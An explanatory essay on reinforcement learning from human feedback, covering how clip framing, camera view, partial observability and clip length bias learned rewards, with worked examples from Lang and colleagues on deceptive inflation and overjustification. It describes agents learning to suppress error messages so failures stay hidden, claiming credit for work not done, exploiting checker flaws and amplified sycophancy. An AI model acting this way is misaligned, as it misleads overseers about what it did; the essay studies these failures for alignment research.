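# How the presentation of trajectories to raters shapes learned reward

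## How does what a rater sees become a reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function gives each step a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. An engineer can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot, for example, but would struggle to define one in code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a program infers a reward function from their judgements, and the learning algorithm trains the policy on that function.

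Raters judge an agent's behaviour from a presentation of it, usually a short video. Whoever designs the presentation chooses where the video starts and stops, the camera position, the playback speed, how much context the rater gets and what question appears on the screen. Any of these choices can change a rater's answer. Whether a changed answer then affects the inferred reward function, and in turn what the agent learns to do, depends on the steps in between.

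### Two clips and a choice

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the built-in reward or the game score. Each agent produced trajectories, which are full records of what the agent observed and did. The software cut continuous segments from these trajectories and showed them to a rater in pairs, as clips of 1 to 2 seconds. The rater could choose the left or right clip, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell". The recorded answer is called a preference label.

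Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for the Atari games they were also told to play the game for five minutes first. They answered in 3 to 5 seconds on average. Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task.

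The policy produced trajectories, raters compared clips from them, and a neural network, the reward model, was updated to fit the answers collected so far, all at the same time. The policy trained on the reward model's scores. On the robot tasks, 700 labels brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as labels computed from the true reward to equally efficient, and they did better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Atari results were more mixed, and with human labels the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. Christiano and colleagues ran each human-feedback condition only once, so small differences between human and computed labels mean little. They also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

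*PrefMoE* (2026), a method for learning rewards from inconsistent raters, still uses the same pairs of segments and the same formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a standard procedure for language models in which raters also compare pairs, but of written responses to one prompt instead of clips.

### From answers to scores

The formula that links labels to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from paired comparisons. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps in clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The model assumes that

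P(rater prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability that a rater picks A over B is modeled as the logistic function of A's summed reward minus B's. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73.1%, and a difference of 3 gives 95.3%. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in rating points into a probability of winning.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from the recorded answers. The reward model begins with arbitrary scores and uses them to predict each answer. When it gives the actual answer a low probability, the training algorithm raises the scores of steps in the preferred clip and lowers those in the other, with larger corrections for worse predictions. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. After many passes through the data, the predicted preference rates match the recorded ones as closely as the network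 allows.

As Liu and colleagues note, only differences in reward can be recovered from labels of this kind, not its absolute level, so practitioners fix the zero point and the scale by convention. The labels also don't identify which moment of a clip made the rater prefer it. The rater judges the clip as a whole, and the network has to spread the credit over individual steps, so it tends to assign reward to any feature that regularly distinguishes winning clips from losing ones.

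### Where presentation enters

A rater watches a display of the agent's behaviour, judges it and gives a label. A reward model is then fitted to the labels and used to train the policy. Presentation choices change the display but are not recorded in the data. The database that Christiano and colleagues describe stores the two segments and the rater's answer, but not the camera position, the playback speed or the wording of the instructions. The reward model for a simulated robot scores the agent's own observations and actions, but the rater watches a rendered video. If something about the video changes the rater's answer, the fitting procedure can account for it only by changing the score of the behaviour.

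Suppose a particular view makes clip A look better than it is by an amount b. The rater then answers according to R(A) − R(B) + b, and the fitted difference is also R(A) − R(B) + b. If every rater sees every clip from that view, b always accompanies the behaviour in the data, so no number of labels can separate it from real quality.

In the 2017 instructions to contractors, one task was to balance a pendulum on a cart that sometimes slid off the side of the screen. Raters were to prefer a pendulum they could see, provided it had not fallen, over one they could not see, so the edge of the picture affected the label regardless of what the pendulum outside it was doing. In the Atari games, a clip that showed the agent dying was "definitely bad", but a clip that began just after the death counted as average play, so the label depended on where the software cut the clip. Christiano and colleagues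 also tested clip length and found longer clips more informative per clip but less informative per frame. The robot tasks originally carried a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The team removed it because people watching the video cannot see torques and so can hardly teach a preference about them.

Presentation also affects which comparisons the reward model is trained on. A "can't tell" answer removes the pair from the database. If a display makes some behaviour hard to follow, more comparisons of that behaviour will be lost this way, and the reward model will have to estimate its value from other behaviour.

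### Random and systematic error

Raters make mistakes under any presentation, but these mistakes do lasting damage mainly when they lean in a consistent direction. Suppose clip A's true reward is 1 higher than clip B's, and raters answer 10% of questions at random. The rate at which they prefer A falls from 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708, and a reward model fitted to that rate puts the difference at about 0.89, which is smaller but still in A's favour. The same holds for every pair, because random answers move preference rates towards 50% but not past it.

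Suppose A and B are equally good, but the camera angle makes A look 0.4 better. A wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.4 where none exists. If A is actually 0.2 worse than B, it still wins 55% of comparisons.

| Source of error | True difference, A minus B | Share of answers for A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 10% of answers random | 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
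| 10% of answers random | 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| View adds 0.4 to A | 0 | 59.9% | 0.40 |
| View adds 0.4 to A | −0.2 | 55.0% | 0.20 |

More labels reduce random error but leave systematic error in place, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. With 100 comparisons of the two equally good clips, the 95% confidence interval for the fitted difference runs from roughly 0 to 0.8, which barely excludes the true difference of 0, if at all. With 10,000 comparisons, it runs from 0.36 to 0.44.

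Christiano and colleagues correct for random error when fitting the reward function by assuming that 10% of answers are random. In the first example, this correction turns 0.708 back into 0.731 and recovers the true difference of 1. Their method does not correct for a misleading view. If raters make no random mistakes, the correction for random error increases the false difference from 0.4 to about 0.45.

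Experiments broadly support the view that random error is tolerable, with exceptions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which continued the 2017 work, measured mistake rates of 5 to 10% among its human raters. Simulated errors at those rates did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that reward models kept improving with more comparisons, along the predicted curve, when noise had changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. That noise came from the Bradley–Terry model itself, so it matched what the fitting method assumes. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which proposes an alternative to Bradley–Terry fitting, cites earlier findings that 10% label error can significantly degrade the trained policy.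 In its own tests, some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as error rates rose to 20%. Random error can therefore do serious harm when labels are few or rewards sparse, even though it does not favour any particular behaviour.

Systematic error favours particular behaviour, and a neural network is well suited to learning it. Training tends to pick up simple rules that explain many labels at once, whether or not anyone intended them. One such rule would be "behaviour that faces the camera scores higher". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes the same point about language models that learn to flatter their users.

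### Why the policy moves towards the flattering view

Training a policy on a reward model means trying variations in behaviour, keeping those that score higher, and repeating this over millions of steps. A small error in the reward model can therefore change what the policy learns, even if it might do no harm when people only use the model to grade existing behaviour. If two ways of doing a task are equally good but the view shown to raters has added 0.4 to the score of one, training tends to favour that one.

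The advantage can also accumulate over trajectories longer than the clips that raters judged. A false advantage of 0.4 over a 25-step clip is 0.016 per step, so a policy that keeps up the favoured behaviour for 1,000 steps collects an extra 16 in reward, ignoring the discount that most algorithms apply to later reward.

For language models, the size of the shift follows a simple formula, because developers usually penalise moving away from the starting policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the formula to a hypothetical bias among raters working under stress. In the ideal optimum, a reward error of size d multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(d/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the paper's example, the bias moves a preference rate from 0.50 to 0.53, which gives a reward error of only 0.12. With λ at 0.1, that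 error more than triples the odds, and an error of 0.4 would multiply them by 55.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result and test part of it. They show that optimisation makes a trait more common when that trait is correlated with high learned reward among the starting model's responses. For questions in which the user states a false belief, they had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest. The bias concerned what the responses said, and the experiment did not vary how raters saw them, so it is evidence only about what optimisation does with a bias already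 in the reward.

Something similar happened with real raters and clips. In Pong and Breakout, the raters in Ibarz and colleagues' study prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball on purpose, since the restart offered an easy hit. This bias again came from the raters' idea of good play rather than from the display, but a bias caused by the display would enter the labels in the same way.

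A policy does not always exploit a bias in its reward. An extra 0.4 for one behaviour does not change the winner if a rival behaviour is truly better by 1 and the policy can find it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, programs that mark a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. They concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that the policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it. In one set of arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker made this error only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally, according to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). A misleading view should therefore do most harm when it reliably makes a behaviour look better than it is, the policy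 can easily produce that behaviour, and no alternative is much better.

Continued labelling offers some protection against agents exploiting errors in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed. When raters kept labelling fresh clips during training, the team found no lasting exploitation of this kind, because raters could mark the new behaviour down as soon as it appeared. But if the camera angle or the cut hides the fault, the fresh labels will contain the same error as the old ones.

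## What is learned when raters cannot see everything that matters?

Christiano and colleagues could drop the penalty on torque, which raters cannot see in a video, because they were testing what raters can teach. An engineer who needs low torque, perhaps to protect the motors, cannot drop it. Suppose a gentle gait earns 10 points for distance and loses 1 for torque, while a forceful gait earns 11 and loses 4. The gentle gait is better, by 9 to 7. A rater who judges the distances correctly from the video, but assumes a torque penalty of 1 for both gaits, will value them at 9 and 10 and choose the forceful one.

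In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does with guesses of this kind. They studied partial observability, where the rater doesn't see everything that determines how good the behaviour was. One of their motivating cases was ChatGPT, whose users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read. Their theory assumes that the agent has full information and only the rater's view is limited.

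### How good the behaviour looks

Let τ stand for a trajectory and G(τ) for its true return, the total reward over the whole trajectory. An observation function O turns the trajectory into what the rater sees, O(τ), such as a video or a log file. Several trajectories can produce the same display. The rater therefore holds a belief, written B(τ′ | o), which is the probability that trajectory τ′ lies behind display o. To value a display, the rater averages the returns of the possible trajectories, weighted by that belief:

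G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) × G(τ′), summed over all trajectories τ′.

When comparing two displays, the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of the true return G. When every display identifies exactly one trajectory, the rater has a full view and G_obs equals G.

Standard RLHF treats each label as a judgement of the trajectory itself. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a display fully determined by the trajectory, it therefore infers G_obs, up to a constant that does not affect the choice of policy. Training then pushes the policy to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good the behaviour looks to the rater, instead of J, the average true return. The gap between G_obs and G has the same effect as the advantage b that a flattering view gave clip A in the earlier example, but here it comes from the rater's belief about the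 part they cannot see.

The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model.

### Two ways to beat the best policy on looks

A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G when the trajectory looks better to a rater than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G when it looks worse. A policy's average errors are the averages of these over the trajectories it produces.

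Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of failure, both relative to a reference policy, which is truly optimal in their main result. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better to raters. The forceful gait is an example because raters overestimate it by 3 points and do not overestimate the gentle gait. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

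A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. It gives up too much return to provide the rater with more accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting telling an adviser about last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

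Their central theorem again assumes that the trajectory fully determines the display. If one policy is optimal in appearance but not in fact, and another is optimal in fact but not in appearance, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof is short. For any single trajectory, overestimation error minus underestimation error equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

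average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J.

The policy that looks best to raters has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down. If overestimation has gone up, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation has gone down, it meets the definition of overjustification, because it is also truly worse.

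The theorem does little more than classify the ways in which training can go wrong. It does not show how often it will or how much will be lost. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality that gives some sense of scale. Compared with the truly best policy, the policy that looks best to the rater must gain at least as much from the rater's errors as it loses in true return. The forceful gait gains 3 points from error and loses 2 in true return.

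Lang and colleagues construct cases in which raters overestimate the learned behaviour but it is still the best available, so overestimation alone does not prove that training produced the wrong behaviour. In other cases, the learned behaviour is better than it looks but still wrong, because the best action looks the same to raters as a terrible one.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

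Two worked examples concern an agent that installs software by typing commands, while the rater reads only a log of the output. In the first, the agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, the software that lets such cards run general computations. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also append "2>/dev/null" to the command, which discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no line in the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further r points, because the rater dislikes it more than an open one. With r = 1, the value in the paper's main tests, a hidden failure subtracts 6 points in total.

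A successful CUDA installation appears in the log whether or not the agent hides errors. A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped there or may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. At a suspicion of 0.5, the rater values the drivers-only log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. The rater values a visible failure correctly, at 1 − 5 = −4.

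The formulas in the paper's appendix give these values for each behaviour:

| Chance that CUDA installs | Behaviour after the drivers | True return | How it looks at suspicion 0.5 | How it looks at suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
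| 10% | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the agent should attempt it and log any errors. But to a rater with a suspicion of 0.5, hiding errors looks better than logging them (4.5 against 3.5), so standard RLHF trains the agent to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the agent's performance by 1.5 points on average. At a suspicion of 0.9, a log that shows only the drivers looks slightly worse than an open failure, so the agent learns to log errors. The learned behaviour changes at a suspicion of 5/(5 + r), here 0.83, where the two logs look equally bad.

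With a 10% chance of success, the installation is not worth attempting, and the agent should stop after the drivers. Standard RLHF does not teach it to stop, however suspicious the rater is. When the rater's suspicion is below 83%, the agent again learns to try the installation and hide any errors. Above 83%, it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail and leave the errors visible, because stopping looks too much like a cover-up. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5 and gains the agent only proof that it has hidden nothing.

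Whatever the rater believes about an ambiguous log, an agent scores better by trying and hiding its failures than by stopping. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while trying and hiding leaves it only when the agent fails and otherwise leaves a log that shows success. The same pattern occurs in Lang and colleagues' appendix with events outside the agent's control. In one example, an episode sometimes begins in a bad state that looks the same as a good one. The policy that looks best to the rater gives up real reward later so that the rater cannot tell which state the episode began in.

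### A log longer than anyone wants

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints errors but prints nothing if it succeeds. A "verbose" option makes it print a long report, which the rater would prefer not to read. Once Python is working, a silent NumPy installation adds 5 points, a failed one subtracts 1, and a successful one with the long report adds 5 − r, or 4 when r = 1.

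The ambiguous log now mentions only Python. Either the agent stopped there or it installed NumPy silently. Call the probability that the rater gives to a silent installation the rater's trust. With a 50% chance of success, the added values are:

| Behaviour after Python | True value | How it looks at trust 0.1 | How it looks at trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install silently | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
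| Install with long report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a trusting rater, the agent learns to stop and gets credit for a library it never installed, which is deceptive inflation. With a sceptical rater, it learns to produce the long report, which is overjustification. The switch happens when the rater's trust falls below (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the chance of success. This threshold is 0.3 here. The agent never learns the silent installation, although it is the best option, because the rater can see its failures but can't tell its successes from stopping.

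Making raters more suspicious of missing information fixes the problem in the CUDA example when the installation is worth attempting. In the NumPy example it only replaces one failure with another, so telling raters to be sceptical cannot be a general remedy.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models and policies on labels from a simulated rater, varying the penalty and the belief. The results matched the predicted boundary in every CUDA setting and all but four NumPy settings. In those four, the agent used the long report although the theory predicted that it would stop.

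### What the labels leave open

A natural fix is to give the learning algorithm the rater's beliefs about what happened. The algorithm can then treat a label as a judgement of all the trajectories the rater thought possible, weighted by the probabilities the rater assigned them. This removes one source of error, but the labels may still not contain enough information to determine the reward.

Two return functions produce the same labels if the difference between them averages to zero, under the rater's belief, on every display, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Lang and colleagues prove that, with a known belief and unlimited labels, the return function is determined up to such differences and a harmless constant. They call the set of these differences the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B contains the return functions that average to zero on every display and im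 Γ contains those that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely. Adding 100 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it then leaves the expected value of every log unchanged. The altered reward function fits the labels as well as the true one does, but an agent trained on it would suppress errors every time.

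In the NumPy example, other logs supply the information missing from the ambiguous log, so no ambiguity remains. The rater can recognise three runs with certainty: the agent did nothing, it failed to install NumPy without Python, or it installed Python and then failed to install NumPy. The value of installing Python and stopping equals the value of the third run minus that of the second plus that of the first. At a trust of 0.1, the rater values the ambiguous log 0.5 points above this, so a silent success must add 0.5/0.1 = 5 points.

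To test the repair, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that used the rater's exact belief, in four settings:

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | Belief included | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | Suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | Suspicion 0.9 | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | Trust 0.9 | Stop | Install silently | Install silently |
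| NumPy | 50% | Trust 0.1 | Long report | Install silently | Install silently |

Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four settings, while the version that accounts for the raters' belief found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second CUDA setting to luck, because the labels there also left the reward function ambiguous. The theory therefore explains the improvement only in the two NumPy settings. In another of their examples, some reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

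The tasks were tiny, and the rater was simulated. The CUDA task has seven states, and the reward model was a list with one number for each state. The rater supplied exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories, equivalent to unlimited labels without noise. In each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works as described, but it is not evidence about what human raters believe when a log or video leaves something out.

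### How much depends on the assumptions

The repair requires knowing the rater's belief. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief causes a correspondingly small error in the inferred returns. How small the error in belief must be depends on the task. In the NumPy example with a true trust of 0.1, an algorithm that assumed 0.2 would divide 0.5 by 0.2 and value a silent success at 2.5 points instead of 5. The long report, at 4 points, would then score higher, and the agent would return to overjustification. Any assumed trust above 0.125 has this effect. Measuring a person's belief that precisely would be difficult, and beliefs differ between raters.

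Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a related problem in which the learning algorithm must infer hidden states using an imperfect model of the environment. They derive a bound on the error in the learned reward, with one term for the limited number of comparisons and another for the imperfect model. More comparisons shrink only the first term. The bound also requires the influence of hidden states to fade quickly enough, since errors in the inferred states could otherwise build up along a trajectory. The result does not cover a wrong model of the rater's belief, but if that error behaves in the same way, collecting more labels will not fix it.

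A second assumption is that the rater's belief stays the same as the agent changes. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment works would give feedback for which J_obs equals J. Such a rater could work out the policy's expected return without looking at the display. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Real raters probably fall between a fixed belief and full knowledge of the policy, since they may notice over time that an agent tends to hide things.

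The paper does not analyse raters who learn, but judging by its numbers, learning seems to help in some cases and not in others. In the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success, if the agent always hides errors, raters who discover this will treat every drivers-only log as a failure. Logging errors then looks like the best choice, which is correct. With a 10% chance, raters whose beliefs about the agent's current behaviour are accurate can still misjudge the alternatives. Suppose the agent starts by always stopping, which is the correct choice. Accurate raters then have no suspicion, so hiding errors looks worth 2 points against 1 for stopping, and training moves the agent towards hiding. Once raters catch on, their suspicion rises to 1, and logging errors looks best at −2.5. An agent that always logs errors never produces a drivers-only log, so raters see nothing that would lower their suspicion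 again.

The theory also assumes that raters weigh all possible trajectories correctly and that their only inconsistency is the randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues regard this as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the theory predicts. In some cases, though, a crude habit might do better than careful weighing. The 2017 instruction to prefer a pendulum that raters could see works much like very high suspicion, and high suspicion produced the right policy in the first CUDA setting.

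A small counterexample in the paper's appendix shows that no rating rule can teach the agent to make the best choice in every situation. An agent can aim for outcome a, b or c, of which c is best. The rater can tell a from the other two, but b and c look identical, and an attempt at c occasionally ends in a. Whatever rule the rater follows, the labels cannot separate b from c, so the reward model gives them the same score. If that score is higher than a's, the agent chooses b, because aiming for c risks ending in a. If it is lower, the agent chooses a.

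### Modelling what raters believe

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose a model in which the rater thinks in terms of features. This is more plausible than assuming that raters hold probability distributions over complete histories of a computer or a robot, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge people do not do. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that people cannot fully evaluate. In the model, each trajectory has some amount of each feature, and its return is a weighted sum of those amounts. The rater applies the same weights to the amounts they believe are present. If raters thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, an algorithm that accounted for this belief could credit their approval to grasping.

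In one example, a person rates computer code on four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They see four blocks of code and miss a vulnerability in one of them. Since they never believe a vulnerability is present, their ratings contain no information about how much they would dislike one. Even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities therefore fits the feedback perfectly.

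Adding a fifth block, in which the person does notice a vulnerability, solves the problem. Suppose a vulnerability is worth −4 to this person and validity is worth +2. Two valid blocks both contain a vulnerability. The person rates the one where they notice it at −2 and the one where they miss it at +2. An algorithm given the person's beliefs about each block takes the difference between the ratings and recovers −4. An algorithm given only the code treats the blocks as equivalent, averages their conflicting ratings to 0, and infers that a vulnerability is worth −2 instead of −4.

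Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The feedback determines the return function if the raters' beliefs, taken across all the displays, vary enough to reconstruct the true features of every possible trajectory. The feedback can therefore determine the return function even when raters misread many displays, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of fault and the algorithm knows what they believed each time. The condition is not met if the presentation always conceals a kind of fault.

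Knowing the exact features in a rater's mind is unrealistic too, so Lang and Forré allow a substitute model of the rater, provided it can express every combination of values and feedback that the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Their example is a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater views the grid from below and so cannot tell up from down. The feedback identifies the reward function if the algorithm builds in the facts that only pressing the button can earn reward and that the rater does not care about the scene's orientation. Without the fact about orientation, the algorithm could learn to reward a press in one arrangement and penalise it in the mirror image without contradicting any feedback.

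Their practical proposal is to use a large pretrained AI model as the substitute. The features are the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes from an input. An engineer fits a weighted sum of these activations to the raters' feedback when the model is given only what the raters saw, then applies the same weights when the model is given the full trajectory. In its simplest form, this method differs from standard RLHF only in that the reward model is fitted on what the raters saw instead of the full trajectory.

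This simple form suits cases where information is entirely missing from the display. If the AI model can understand a display better than the rater can, it also has to reproduce the rater's misunderstandings. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, weaker version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model may imitate a person's answers while its activations still reflect the truth. Preference labels also determine the values of displays only up to a constant, and when activations are used as features, this ambiguity can distort the values of full trajectories. The paper is entirely theoretical and does not test the proposal.

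Li and colleagues doubt that modelling beliefs will carry over to open-ended tasks, where nobody can list in advance what an evaluator might believe. They instead propose that a language model separate from the evaluator, the monitor, read the agent's full trajectory and write a critique of any deception it finds. Another model checks the critique against the trajectory, and the agent loses reward if the checker confirms it. They prove that, with a perfect checker, the agent stops deceiving when the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain from the evaluator's errors.

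They tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. It outperformed the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a shopping task on success without deception. They compared it only with other training and monitoring methods, so the results do not show whether monitoring works better than modelling beliefs. The method also requires a complete record that the monitor can understand, and it penalises only deception. It would not penalise an agent for printing the long NumPy report, since every line of the report is true.

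## How does clip length change the learned reward?

A clip shows everything in view for a second or two and nothing before or after, while the installation logs in the earlier examples covered the whole task but left out some of what happened. Longer clips show more of the task, but raters can judge fewer of them in an hour, and each answer covers more steps without indicating which ones mattered.

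### Choosing a length to save rater time

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for the simulated robots (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) and 1.7-second clips for the Atari games (25 steps). Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips. For longer clips, judging time increased roughly linearly with length. The team tried to pick the shortest length at which judging time increased this way.

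Trimming a clip below that length saves little time, because the rater still has to work out what is going on. Longer clips take more time to rate. The paper doesn't report how much more useful longer clips were per clip, or how much less useful they were per frame. Riad Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. The 2017 team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as they did, in less than 10 times the human time.

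On the robot tasks, the team would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames to match the results they got with clips. They computed the labels for this test from the true reward, so human confusion cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a comparison of two frames provides information about two steps, while a comparison of two clips covers 30 to 120. In Atari games, clips also prevent some ties. Points are rare in some games, so two short excerpts often contain none, and a label computed from the score then records no preference.

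Christiano's team suggest that short clips of the Atari game Q*bert may be confusing and hard for people to evaluate. The player must change the colour of every cube in a pyramid to finish a level. Agents trained on human labels never finished the first level, while those trained on computed labels eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Confusing clips could explain this gap, but so could the team's other explanations for weak results in Atari, such as contractors who disagreed with each other or labelled at uneven rates. The team did not report a run with longer clips, which would have tested the idea.

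Their rule for choosing a clip length makes good use of rater time, but it includes no check of whether raters can tell good behaviour from bad in clips of that length.

### A clip ends before its consequences do

The Bradley–Terry formula compares the summed rewards of two clips. This sum, called the partial return, doesn't include how the clip affects what can happen afterwards.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car is heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, but the first has the higher partial return because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet.

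They propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best available ones. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward an agent can still earn from situation s. In a task without chance events,

regret = V\*(start of clip) − (partial return + V\*(end of clip)).

The bracketed term is the total reward the agent will reach if it plays perfectly after the clip ends. Regret is the amount by which this falls short of the total from perfect play from the start of the clip, so a clip of faultless decisions has a regret of 0. The regret model of preference keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's summed reward with its negative regret.

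A small delivery game shows how much the two can differ. Each move gives a reward of −1, a coin gives +1 and can be taken once, and reaching the goal gives +50. Two clips each start four moves from the goal and last three moves.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Three moves away from the goal, two coins | Three moves towards the goal, no coins |
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 7 | 1 |
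| Best reward still to come | 43 | 49 |
| Total if played to the end | 42 | 46 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

A rater who adds up what the clip shows will favour A by 2 points and choose it 88% of the time. A rater who judges by regret will favour B by 4 points and choose it 98% of the time.

Now suppose that raters think ahead, but the algorithm treats them as adding up the rewards in each clip. To fit a 98% preference for B, the learned rewards in B must sum to 4 points more than those in A. Both clips contain three moves, so the penalty for moving cancels out. If the reward model can score only moves, coins and the goal, the two coins must be worth −4 together, or −2 each, even though the raters think a coin is worth 1. An agent trained on this reward would steer around coins directly on its route.

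| How raters judge | Share choosing B | Coin value fitted by an algorithm that assumes sums |
|---|---|---|
| All add up the clip | 12% | 1 |
| Half add up, half think ahead | 55% | −0.1 |
| All think ahead | 98% | −2 |

A reward model that can also detect the direction of travel can instead fit the same answers by leaving the coin at 1 and scoring each move towards the goal 2 points above a move away from it. Three such moves give B a lead of 6, which the coins reduce to 4. This reward already includes the raters' foresight, which can make learning easier. A 2024 follow-up led by Knox, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, concludes that the mistake is not particularly harmful to the trained policy if engineers deal with one specific pitfall. But the learned reward now scores how good each decision was on that map instead of describing what people value.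 If the goal moves, it will wrongly reward moves towards the old location.

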